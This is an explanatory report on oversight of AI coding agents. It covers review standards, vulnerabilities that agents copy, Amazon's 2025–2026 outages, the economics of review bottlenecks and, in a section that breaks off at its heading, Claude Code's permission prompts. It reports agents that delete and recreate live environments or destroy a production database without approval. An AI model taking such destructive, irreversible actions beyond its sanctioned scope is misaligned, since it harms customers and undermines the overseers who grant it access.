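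A company can also hold people responsible without making anyone read every change. Harjot Gill, the chief executive of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes ship without human review. CodeRabbit records the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review must send their changes to a human reviewer until their record improves. Gill has an obvious interest in showing that companies can cut human review, but the arrangement is coherent and gives engineers a reason to be careful about what they hand to an agent.

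It depends on the company counting defects, though. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organizations tracked defects that reached production, while 30% said theirs tracked token use and 24% said theirs tracked no review metrics at all. A defect record also comes too late for a mistake that can't be undone. Gill would still send changes to payment logic, authorization rules and database structure to an engineer who owns that area, much as Armstrong kept people in charge of the systems that move money at Coinbase.

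Most firms have not drawn that line clearly. Only 14% of respondents said their organizations had well-defined standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. Another 42% said their organizations applied guidelines inconsistently, and 42% said each team decided for itself. Some 47% said their organizations relied on agents to review code those same agents had written, which makes it harder to tell who judged the change to be safe. Reviewers can't sensibly decide where to focus under these conditions, and 68% of respondents said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed a closer look.

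### Security flaws that multiply

A security flaw can go unnoticed for years because the software still works and passes its tests. Nobody reverts the change, so the revert rates above would mostly miss it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes how agents could spread such flaws. Agents read existing code to learn a project's conventions, and an agent that doesn't recognize an unsafe pattern may copy it into new code. Suppose the shop's search page puts whatever a customer types straight into a database command, which lets an attacker add commands of their own. An agent that builds a gift-card page by copying the search page will copy that flaw too.

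People copy unsafe code too, but more slowly than agents do. Agents' speed can also help defenders, because once somebody has found a flaw, an agent can search the whole repository for other copies. The storage maintainers have begun using AI to look for bugs in their old code as well as in new changes. Whether flaws spread faster than people find them therefore depends on whether a team uses agents both to write code and to search it for flaws.

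Measurements of how often agents introduce security flaws conflict. Baumann and colleagues scanned the code before and after each change in their 2026 data using Semgrep, a program that detects known dangerous patterns. Changes in which an agent wrote at least 99% of the lines introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. The rate for code that people and agents wrote together was much closer to the human rate. In data from December 2024 to July 2025, Kraishan found suspicious patterns in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's, with similar rates per line.

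One reason for the conflict may be the choice of agent. About 69% of the data in *SWE-chat* comes from Claude Code, which was the outlier in Kraishan's study. Kraishan found suspicious patterns in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, though these were also far larger than other agents' pull requests. Kraishan used simple text searches for eight kinds of weakness, which miss flaws that depend on context. The samples also differed. Kraishan studied fairly popular projects, while Baumann and colleagues studied early adopters who had agreed to share their sessions.

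*SWE-chat* is the better guide to current practice because its code is newer and it records who wrote each line. But the 3.8 figure doesn't compare agents with people doing the same work. Developers may give agents whole web applications, where such flaws are common, and write the safer parts themselves.

Improta and Liguori (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, made a closer comparison by having three families of AI models write their own versions of functions that people had written in Python, Java and C. This gave 787,562 pairs. The models' code had more security problems than the human code in Python and Java, and more severe ones, but fewer serious memory errors in C. The models worked only from descriptions of the functions, without a repository to explore, so the result applies more to coding assistants than to agents.

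Developers' attitudes give some support to the hope that better models will solve the problem. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), an April survey of 1,100 people, 44% strongly agreed that security concerns were a barrier to using agents, down from 56% a year earlier. But 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own.

Tests of the models themselves are less encouraging. Veracode, which sells code security, has tracked more than 100 models on programming tasks where an insecure solution is possible. Their syntax is nearly perfect (Underhill, 2026, *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*), but by July their security pass rate had stalled at 56% (Constantin, 2026, *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*), compared with 55% a year earlier. A company can do better than the average by choosing its model well, since the best that summer, GPT-5.5,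 passed 68% (Trent, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*). By October, Claude and GPT-6 had taken the lead, but Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, described progress as slow.

Those pass rates come from tasks in which the models received no security guidance, and they do not show how many people would have passed. They still suggest that a model can get much better at writing working code without its code getting much safer. An executive who expects the next release to remove the need for security checks is therefore taking a risk.

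However, not every check needs a human. Semgrep found the vulnerabilities in *SWE-chat* automatically, so a merge gate that ran the same scan could have blocked those changes without waiting for a reviewer. A person would still have to look for flaws that no scanner recognizes, such as a refund page that lets one customer claim another's money.

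## The Amazon outages and the dispute over senior sign-off

Between December 2025 and March 2026, several of Amazon's systems failed, and newspapers linked the failures to its AI tools. Amazon disputes most of that link. Some of the facts remain uncertain because the evidence against the company comes mainly from leaked documents and anonymous employees, and its defense is limited to short public statements.

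### December 2025: Kiro and Cost Explorer

In mid-December, Cost Explorer stopped working for 13 hours in part of mainland China. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, use the tool to track their spending. The *Financial Times* reported the outage on February 19, citing four people familiar with the matter, and GeekWire presented the newspaper's account alongside Amazon's. According to the *Financial Times*, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings on which a service runs. Engineers often rebuild an environment from scratch during testing, but rebuilding a live one can leave customers without the service until the work is finished.

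Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". A role, the set of permissions under which a person or program acts, had allowed too much. Amazon said the interruption was brief and affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that the statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon acknowledged that AI tools were involved but called this a "coincidence".

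Two checks should have prevented the deletion. Amazon told CRN that Kiro asks for authorization before any action unless the user configures it otherwise (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reports that Kiro also normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes changes. In this case, it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than anyone expected. Amazon's statements don't make clear whether the engineer approved the deletion or had set Kiro to act without asking. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervening, which suggests that nobody approved the deletion.

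The same employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Several employees linked the second one to AI tools as well. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event did happen, but elsewhere in Amazon.

### March 2026: four severe incidents in a week

On March 2, shoppers on Amazon's marketplaces saw wrong delivery times when they added items to their carts. According to NDTV, *Business Insider* obtained internal documents with estimates of about 1.6 million website errors and 120,000 lost orders from the incident. An excerpt in *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* shows that an internal review named Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, as one of the main contributors.

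On March 5 Amazon's online store failed for about six hours. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". According to the internal documents, the outage lost Amazon 6.3 million orders and was caused by a production change that someone had deployed without the formal documentation and approval process.

Senior vice-president Dave Treadwell, who later told staff not to use AI just for the sake of it, devoted part of a weekly operations meeting on March 10 to the outages. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established", according to The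 Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

Somebody deleted the reference to AI from the note before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says the *Financial Times* saw both versions, while *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the same finding to CNBC. The reports don't establish whether the deletion was an attempt to protect the reputation of Amazon's AI tools or a correction after engineers had looked further into the causes.

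In its second rebuttal, published on March 11, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, Amazon said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that the *Financial Times* had corrected "some of its initial assertions" but didn't say which ones, so readers can't tell from the rebuttal how much of the original report the newspaper withdrew.

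Much of both the note and the rebuttal can be true, because Amazon's count covers outages from one week, while the trend in the note went back to the third quarter of 2025. "AI-assisted" is also broader than "AI-written". If an engineer asks Q how to change a setting and then types the change herself, AI has assisted the change without writing any code.

If only one incident involved AI tools, it was presumably the one on March 2, in which the internal review named Q as a main contributor. This finding conflicts with Amazon's statement that the cause of its one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI". The statement is hard to defend, since the engineer acted on wrong advice from an AI tool.

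However, critics have overstated the role of AI in the larger outage. Roytburg's headline attributes the website's crash to the bad advice, and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* also treats the six-hour failure as a lesson about AI agents. The reported documents describe no role for AI in the March 5 outage, when Amazon lost more than 50 times as many orders as in the March 2 outage. AI might still have contributed indirectly, for example by giving reviewers more changes to check, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

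### The disputed rule and the 90-day reset

According to the *Financial Times*, Treadwell told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. The Decoder reported this as a rule already in force. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It made a narrower denial to the trade magazine Canadian Occupational Safety, whose article *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports the company as saying that these engineers do not need senior sign-off on *every* AI-assisted change. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon then dropped or limited, or the *Financial Times* may have misread his email. Wharton's commentary presents the extra senior reviews as fact, but other firms should be wary of citing Amazon as a precedent for such reviews.

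There is better evidence for a different set of restrictions. *Business Insider* reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 "Tier-1" systems, whose failure can directly affect customers. According to NDTV's summary, engineers had to get two people to review a change, record it in an internal documentation and approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell called these temporary practices "controlled friction". They are compatible with Amazon's denial because they apply to changes in certain systems whether or not anyone used AI.

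The reset is also the better design. A rule for AI-assisted changes has to define which changes count, and at a company that wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, that definition would either cover nearly everything or depend on engineers volunteering that they had used AI. The reported rule would also have exempted senior engineers. Nolan cites a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which senior engineers shipped nearly 2.5 times as much AI-generated code as junior ones. Senior engineers may well catch more of the mistakes in that code, but any they miss in the checkout would still lose orders. The reset would require two reviewers for a senior engineer's change to the checkout, while still letting a junior engineer alter a minor internal page without extra delay.

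### Which safeguard would have stopped each incident

The published descriptions are short, so any answer involves some guesswork. The table compares the reported sign-off rule with three other safeguards.

| Safeguard | December: Cost Explorer | March 2: wrong delivery times | March 5: six-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Yes, if they ruled out deletion | Might have limited the damage | Yes, if they blocked unapproved changes |
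| Peer review of production changes | Probably, if it came before the deletion | Only if the reviewer noticed the bad advice | Probably, if nobody could skip it |
| Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes | Only if it covered actions as well as code | Possibly | No, on the reported facts |
| Current documentation | Unlikely | Probably | Unlikely |

Narrower permissions would have been the surest protection in December, because a role that could not delete the environment would have stopped Kiro from doing so even if no one was supervising it. Kyler Middleton, a principal software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, whether or not they use AI.

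Peer review would probably have worked too, because a plan to delete a live environment is much easier to spot than a subtle bug. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for "production access". That could mean that a colleague checks each change, or only who receives access. The second would be weaker, since a reviewer could reasonably grant an engineer access without foreseeing what her agent would do with it.

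The March 2 incident began with an outdated wiki page. Amazon said it had "updated internal guidance", which should stop the same advice from misleading someone else, but a company of its size must have many other old pages. Wharton's suggestion that firms force agents to cite up-to-date sources would help more generally, because an engineer who sees that a page is four years old has a reason to check it. The case for senior sign-off is also strongest in this incident, because someone who had worked on the system for years might have remembered that it no longer worked as the page described, while a colleague who had read the same page might have approved the change.

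Even then, the mistake did not have to spread so far. Amazon said its own systems had allowed an engineering team's error "to have broader impact than it should have". Treadwell wrote that some updates had spread widely because control planes, the software that manages other systems, lacked suitable safeguards, according to Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*. If a change reaches one small marketplace first and the system halts it when errors rise, customers elsewhere never see the wrong delivery times, even if no one recognized the mistake in advance.

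The March 5 outage is the clearest evidence against just adding approvals, because an approval process already existed and somebody deployed the change without it. Treadwell's document also traced some of the earlier failures to two-person authorization that was either missing or bypassed. Requiring a third approval would not have helped if the deployment system accepted changes with none. Amazon needed the equivalent of a merge gate for production. Such a gate needs an emergency override so that engineers can repair an outage quickly, but the system should record each use of the override and somebody should review it afterwards.

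### "User error" and "AI error"

Amazon argues mainly that the December outage could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. Anyone using that role could have deleted the environment, but this explains only why the deletion was possible. According to the *Financial Times*, it was Kiro that chose to delete a live environment in order to fix it, and the role doesn't explain that choice.

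As a hypothetical example, suppose one role in 50 is too broad and an agent picks a destructive fix in one task out of 1,000. If the two are independent, the agent causes an outage in about one task in 50,000. If engineers working by hand under the same roles pick a destructive fix only once in 20,000 tasks, they cause an outage about once in a million tasks. The agent then causes outages 20 times as often, even though the "user error" of overly broad roles is the same in both cases. Amazon could halve the agent's outages by halving either rate. "User error" and "AI error" can therefore both contribute to an outage, and showing that one was present doesn't rule out the other.

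Amazon gave no figures for how often agents and people make such choices. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, has since described a very similar problem as a fault in how agents behave. He told *The Register* that an agent asked to upgrade a database may become fixated on deleting and recreating it, with no attacker involved (summarized in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). Brandwine was describing a general pattern, not necessarily the December incident, but if the pattern is common enough to need a remedy, "coincidence" is a poor description of Kiro's part in the outage.

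His remedy was to explain in the agent's instructions why an action would cause an outage, which he said worked much better than merely forbidding it. That should make destructive choices rarer, but it can't make them impossible. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that AI guardrails are "suggestions rather than hard boundaries". For an action as damaging as deleting a live system, a company should want both the explanation and an agent role that doesn't permit the action.

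Alexey Grigorev, an engineer whose case Nolan describes, made less effort to separate his own error from the agent's. He was using Claude Code to update a website when it destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data. He had made a small mistake setting up his new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the real parts of the system from those that were safe to delete, and the agent proceeded without recognizing that the system was live. He recovered the data with help from AWS support and later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish.

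Amazon sells Kiro to its customers, so it has a commercial interest in blaming something other than the tool. Quinn (2026), a cloud-cost consultant, argues in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that the company is protecting its AI's reputation at its engineers' expense. Quinn couldn't recall AWS previously publishing a post to demand corrections to coverage of a routine disruption. When a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services, Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. That software malfunctioned, whereas Kiro may have worked as designed and still taken the wrong action, but the difference matters little to an engineer whose service goes down.

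The "user error" may not have been made by the person who ran Kiro, since someone else may have set up the role, and Amazon said that the permissions were broader than expected. It is reasonable to hold an engineer responsible for her agent's actions if she knows what it can do. Otherwise, correcting the role is more useful, and Amazon's new safeguards suggest that it understood this better than its public statements indicated.

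### Who would do the reviewing

Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Quinn objects that mandatory peer review needs the people Amazon has been laying off. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that efficiency gains from AI would let the company employ fewer people, though he later attributed the October cuts to culture. If the company was counting on AI to save labor, extra review reduces that saving.

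Amazon lost fewer than 30,000 reviewers, because the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, according to Roytburg. It is unclear how many of those who left could have reviewed a change to the checkout. The objection still counts against a broad sign-off rule, which would put the work on a small group. For example, a senior engineer might have six junior and mid-level colleagues who each produce three AI-assisted changes a day. At 20 minutes per change, signing off on all 18 would take her six hours. If only three of those changes touched critical systems and each needed two reviewers, the reviews would take the whole team two hours in total, and she would not have to do all of them.

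Senior engineers also lose time when review is skipped, because they often have to repair what goes wrong. A London engineer at an enterprise software company told Nolan that the time saved by having lower-paid staff write code with AI was offset when a much better-paid colleague had to fix it. In the Fastly survey, nearly 30% of senior engineers said correcting AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior engineers. Some of the hours spent on sign-off would therefore replace hours of repair, but only if reviewers catch the important mistakes.

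They are less likely to do so when the queue is long. Brandwine said that people repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions start by doing a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The decline may be slower in code review. As Hembree notes, Amazon also stands to sell more AI services if customers stop insisting on human approval. But an Amazon engineer told Nolan anonymously that people were relying on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". If that is at all common at Amazon, a second required signature could easily become a formality.

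Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, told Rogelberg that he opposed "speed for its own sake", not AI deployment. Limiting the extra reviews to critical systems fits that view, but would be harder to justify if Amazon gave the remaining engineers no time to do them.

### What has happened since

If the reset ran for its planned 90 days, it ended around the middle of June. Amazon does not appear to have published any results, such as how often the 335 systems failed during the reset or how long changes had to wait. Outages could fall just because engineers who face more paperwork deploy less, so a better test of the second reviewer would be to compare failures per change with those of similar systems outside the reset. Treadwell had also promised "more durable solutions" that combine fixed rules with safeguards run by AI agents, but it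 is not clear how many of these Amazon has built.

In the October memo, Terkowitz emphasized results but acknowledged that long-term outcomes can be slow to appear and hard to separate from other trends. An outage is one of the few outcomes that appear immediately, but the March documents show that people can still disagree about its cause.

In a June interview, Brandwine described a more specific arrangement, which he called "accountability end to end". A person remains responsible for an agent's work even when nobody approves each step. If his own agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, he said, "that's still my responsibility". Every agent at Amazon now has its own identity, so the logs record that an agent acted on an engineer's behalf rather than that the engineer acted. An agent with its own identity can also have fewer permissions than its operator, which could have prevented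 the December deletion. But someone still has to configure those permissions correctly, and Amazon itself attributed the deletion to misconfigured permissions.

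## How review limits the gains from faster coding

The LeadDev respondents who called review the biggest bottleneck were giving an opinion, and engineers who dislike their review queue may exaggerate the delay it causes. Two groups of economists examined records of developers' work, and both found that AI agents greatly increased how much code people wrote but had a much smaller effect on how much software they finished.

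### More code at some 700 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied companies that use Jellyfish, a platform that tracks the activity of engineering teams. The August version of their paper covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The events include code changes, calendar entries and tasks in Jira, a program teams use to list their work and mark it finished.

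The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Harvard economists Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design. It compares the change in each firm's output after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted. The comparison is valid only if output at both groups of firms would have changed similarly without the tools. Chen and Stratton think it would have, because security checks, legal approval and pilots delayed some firms much longer than others for reasons that probably had little to do with growth.

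Coding assistants had small effects. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits (saved sets of changes) by 20% and pull requests by 23%. But the numbers of Jira tasks and projects that teams completed did not rise significantly, and the estimates ruled out a gain in output of more than 12%. Teams were not taking on bigger tasks either. The economists predicted how long each task would take an engineer, and the average did not change.

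The finding on output changed when the economists revised the paper in November. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes the new version, which uses data on 445 million events at 655 firms through August 2026. Lines of code rose by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and finished tasks by 13.7%, a result the economists call borderline. That is more than the 12% they had treated as the upper limit in August, so it is no longer safe to say that agents add nothing to finished work. Still, finished tasks rose less than half as much as pull requests.

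Meanwhile, the time from submitting a pull request to approval rose 56.1%. Changes waited nearly 60% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change, and the August version also found that a larger share of changes needed revisions.

A longer wait does not reduce output by itself. If every change waits three days instead of two, the team still finishes as many each month, but each one a day later. Output falls if the queue keeps growing, if people abandon changes, or if engineers have to review when they would otherwise be writing code. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms' coding labor fell by 22.7% while their review labor rose by 43.4%, which suggests that engineers did review at the expense of writing code.

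A growing queue of code awaiting review can also be a problem. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) describes one at Assembled, the software company where Wang is chief technology officer. After its engineers began using agents, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16. They created more pull requests but merged only slightly more, and it became normal for one engineer to have dozens waiting.

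Output may have risen so little for other reasons. Jellyfish, commenting on an earlier version of the Harvard study, suggested that companies were giving AI mostly low-risk maintenance work, that gains might take time to appear, and that engineers might be spending the time they saved on testing or more thorough reviews. The idea that gains take time has some support, since the estimate rose when the economists added newer data. More thorough reviews could also explain why reviews took longer, but they would not explain why changes waited longer for a review to start. That longer wait suggests that reviewers were short of time.

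The blog post *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* reports a similar pattern in June 2025 figures from another company, Faros AI, on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and completed 21% more tasks, but their review time was 91% longer. This is weaker evidence than the Harvard study because teams that use AI heavily may differ from others in many ways.

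### From commits to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools. It matches each one with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have made a less reliable comparison, because many of them might have been using AI without leaving any public trace.

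The table shows how much each type of tool added to a developer's weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Supervised agents work alongside the developer, while autonomous agents take a task and return a pull request.

| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
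| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | No estimate |

Together, the three types raised commits by about 180%, projects by 50%, and releases (the packaged versions that developers publish for users) by 30%. Comparing 180% with 30% slightly overstates the gap, because autonomous agents cannot publish releases themselves and so contribute nothing to the 30%. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still almost five times the rise in releases.

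Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make any tool seem to raise output. To check, the economists applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Adoption of Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a rise of about 23%, though some of that may be a real productivity gain. Busy periods could therefore explain some of the 109% rise in commits associated with supervised agents, but probably not most of it.

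The figure for releases is less certain. It comes from the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool, and it varies widely by product. Claude Code raised releases by 29%, while the estimates for Codex and for GitHub's supervised agent were close to zero. The developers who chose Claude Code may already have been more skilled.

Demirer and colleagues show that much of the gain disappears after the code is written, but Chen and Stratton's review times are better evidence that review is one of the reasons. Between a commit and a release, somebody may also have to test the software, settle its design and decide that it is ready, and a person with a hobby project may do all of this without a reviewer.

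### Why faster coding has a ceiling

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. At each stage, people combine the previous stage's output with new effort. For example, somebody must assemble and check lines of code before they become a pull request.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At zero, more of one doesn't help at all, just as extra car bodies are no use to a factory that has run out of engines. Above one, a large supply of one input can mostly replace the other. The economists estimate the elasticity at 0.25, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people to check it.

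A simplified version with only coding and review shows how this works. If both have equal weight and the elasticity is 0.5, the formula is:

output = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/R)

Here C is how much code a team can write and R is how much it can review, each relative to its level before AI. Suppose C rises to 2.8, matching the 180% rise in commits, while R stays at 1. Output is then 1/(0.5/2.8 + 0.5), or about 1.47 times its old level. Even if C were infinite, output could only double, because the 0.5 for review would remain.

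| Coding (C) | Review (R) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.47 |
| 5.6 | 1 | 1.70 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.68 |
| 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.24 |

Once coding is 2.8 times as fast, increasing review capacity by 20% helps almost as much as doubling coding speed again. In the last row, agents' code is harder to check, so the same reviewers get through 20% less of it, and about half of the 47% gain disappears.

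The economists' lower elasticity makes the ceiling lower still. The general formula, with elasticity σ, is:

output = (0.5·C^ρ + 0.5·R^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

An elasticity of 0.5 gives ρ = −1, which is the simple version above. An elasticity of 0.25 gives ρ = −3. Output then rises only 1.24-fold when coding speed rises 2.8-fold, and it can't rise more than 1.26-fold however fast coding becomes.

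The full model has five steps between writing lines and publishing a release, and the work from the previous stage has a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5. With these values, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. Autocomplete raised them by 10%, so on this model the tools of 2022 had already produced nearly all the gain possible from faster typing. Agents raised releases by more, and the economists attribute this to agents also helping with later stages, such as preparing commits and pull requests.

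These ceilings depend on the model's assumptions. Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution from autocomplete alone, assumed it was the same at every step, and call their production function highly stylized. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), objects that programming is not a conveyor belt and that a single commit often changes fifty files, but accepts that the model is useful for locating human bottlenecks. The calculation also holds human effort at the later stages fixed, whereas Chen and Stratton found that firms were moving labor from coding to review, which raises the ceiling. The estimate is better evidence that code and human effort are poor substitutes than that the elasticity between them is exactly 0.25.

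### Quality, value and newer models

Finished tasks may contain mistakes, and releases may have no users. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents. This is reassuring, but a misplaced button and a failed checkout each count as one bug report, and the study has no data on outages. One engineer the economists interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated commits, after which the company required senior approval for all AI-generated code. Amazon denied having this rule, and a single interview can't show how common it is.

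Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% over 2025. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or users had no time to find the good ones. In either case, faster code review would not have helped much. An executive who wants more customers may have to look for the bottleneck outside engineering.

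The main estimates also leave out how long people worked. Scientific American describes a report on more than 500 developers by Multitudes, which sells tools for improving software teams. The developers merged 27.2% more pull requests, but there were signs that AI had lengthened their working hours. If engineers review the extra code in the evening, the added work looks like a productivity gain when output is measured per developer.

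Newer models could change the results in either direction. Most of the agents in the GitHub study date from 2025, and the effect of Claude Code on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 that November. Better models might write code that needs less checking, which would ease the review bottleneck, or they might produce more code to review. The rise in Chen and Stratton's output estimate between August and November gives some support to the first possibility, although the revised sample also contains different firms.

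Findings about AI coding tools can quickly become outdated. In a 2025 randomized trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, experienced developers were 19% slower with AI tools than without them. The researchers told Fortune at the time that the trial measured the technology at one moment and that later tools might help. Demirer and colleagues cite other studies of agents that found gains of 35–40%.

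METR's later study, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), examined one month of Claude Code sessions from seven of its own technical staff and used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. METR warned that the results probably overstate the savings. The sessions exclude tasks that people did without AI, and people usually work on what they know best, so they would have been faster than the engineer assumed in the estimates. The model's estimates had been checked against only 34 known cases. Neither the trial nor the transcript analysis can show whether a whole company delivers more, because both measure individuals working on separate tasks.

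The research program DORA studies how whole teams deliver software. Its 2024 report estimated that each increase of 25 percentage points in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput, the rate at which teams deliver changes, and a 7.2% fall in stability, which reflects how rarely those changes cause failures. In DORA's 2025 report, AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. These are correlations from surveys, but they are a reason not to judge agents by speed alone.

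### More review or less

Both sides of the dispute over oversight can cite these results. In the simplified formula, a company that has already sped up its coding gains most by raising R. It can do this by giving reviewers more time and teaching more people how each part of the system works, or by letting software approve some changes so that the same reviewers cover only the rest. The formula treats these two policies alike because it counts a change as finished once it is approved, whether or not anybody understood it.

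Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer suggests managers move people to the late stages where work gets stuck and use AI to cut the red tape around approvals. He adds that AI can clear such obstacles as long as they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Much code review does depend on such knowledge. In Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews.

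Review capacity is hard to increase quickly. A new hire can write code with an agent in her first week, but she may need months to learn enough about the checkout code to judge a change to it. Woodruff suggests giving reviewers less to read, through smaller changes and better tests, and having authors review their own generated code first.

He considers the bottleneck a sign that review is working. In his account, more changes arrive, many of lower quality, and reviewers send them back, so customers don't report more bugs. This is reasonable, but bug reports would also stay level if the agents' code were sound and reviewers spent the extra time arguing about style. The published figures don't show which happened.

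Wang's company chose less human review and built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk pull requests. He calls the early results very promising. Other firms may have room to do the same, since 79.1% of those in the Harvard study had adopted AI review tools but people still did most of the reviewing. However, letting some changes skip human review will always shorten the queue, so to judge the policy, a company also needs to know how many of those changes later failed.

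The possible gain from faster review is large enough to tempt executives. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of software output up to 2031, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. Woodruff worries that companies will chase the higher figure by approving changes automatically or setting targets for merge times. Approval times would fall just as if reviewers had become faster, and it might take months for anyone to notice the difference.

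A company can also slow the flow of new changes. *The Final Bottleneck* gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not already trust. A company could instead limit how many unreviewed changes each engineer may have open. This may not reduce output. In the simplified formula, a team that cuts its coding from 2.8 times the old level to 2 times and uses the time saved to review 20% more code raises its output from 1.47 to 1.50.

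A company needs to know what its reviewers catch to decide how much review to require. If reviewing a minor change costs $80 in reviewers' time and delay, and one review in 50 prevents a fault, review pays for itself only when the average prevented fault would have cost more than $4,000. A mistake in the checkout could easily cost that much, but a mistake on a help page rarely would. Companies could roughly estimate how often review prevents faults by checking their own records to see whether reviewers' comments led to corrections that mattered or only to tidier code.

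A randomized trial would give a firmer answer. A company could randomly send half of its low-risk changes to a human reviewer and merge the other half after automated checks alone, then compare failures, repair time and reverts over several months. If the two groups did equally well, the company could safely drop human review for that kind of change. If the unreviewed half caused expensive failures, the company should spend more on reviewers, even if that meant losing some speed.

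The trial would have to be large because failures are rare. If one reviewed change in 200 fails and skipping review doubles that rate, each group needs about 4,700 changes for a good chance of detecting the difference. A company whose 200 engineers each merge one low-risk change every working day would need a little over two months to collect enough for both groups, plus time for the faults to appear. A team of ten would need almost four years, and would be using different agents by then.

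## Permission prompts and the automated approver in Claude Code

A company may have to run its own trial to learn what its code reviewers catch, but Anthropic has published figures on action approval. It counted how people answer Claude Code's permission prompts and tested people's decisions against auto mode, in which a classifier decides. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let the agent run for longer, so its figures deserve more weight than the conclusions it draws from them.

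### How people answer prompts

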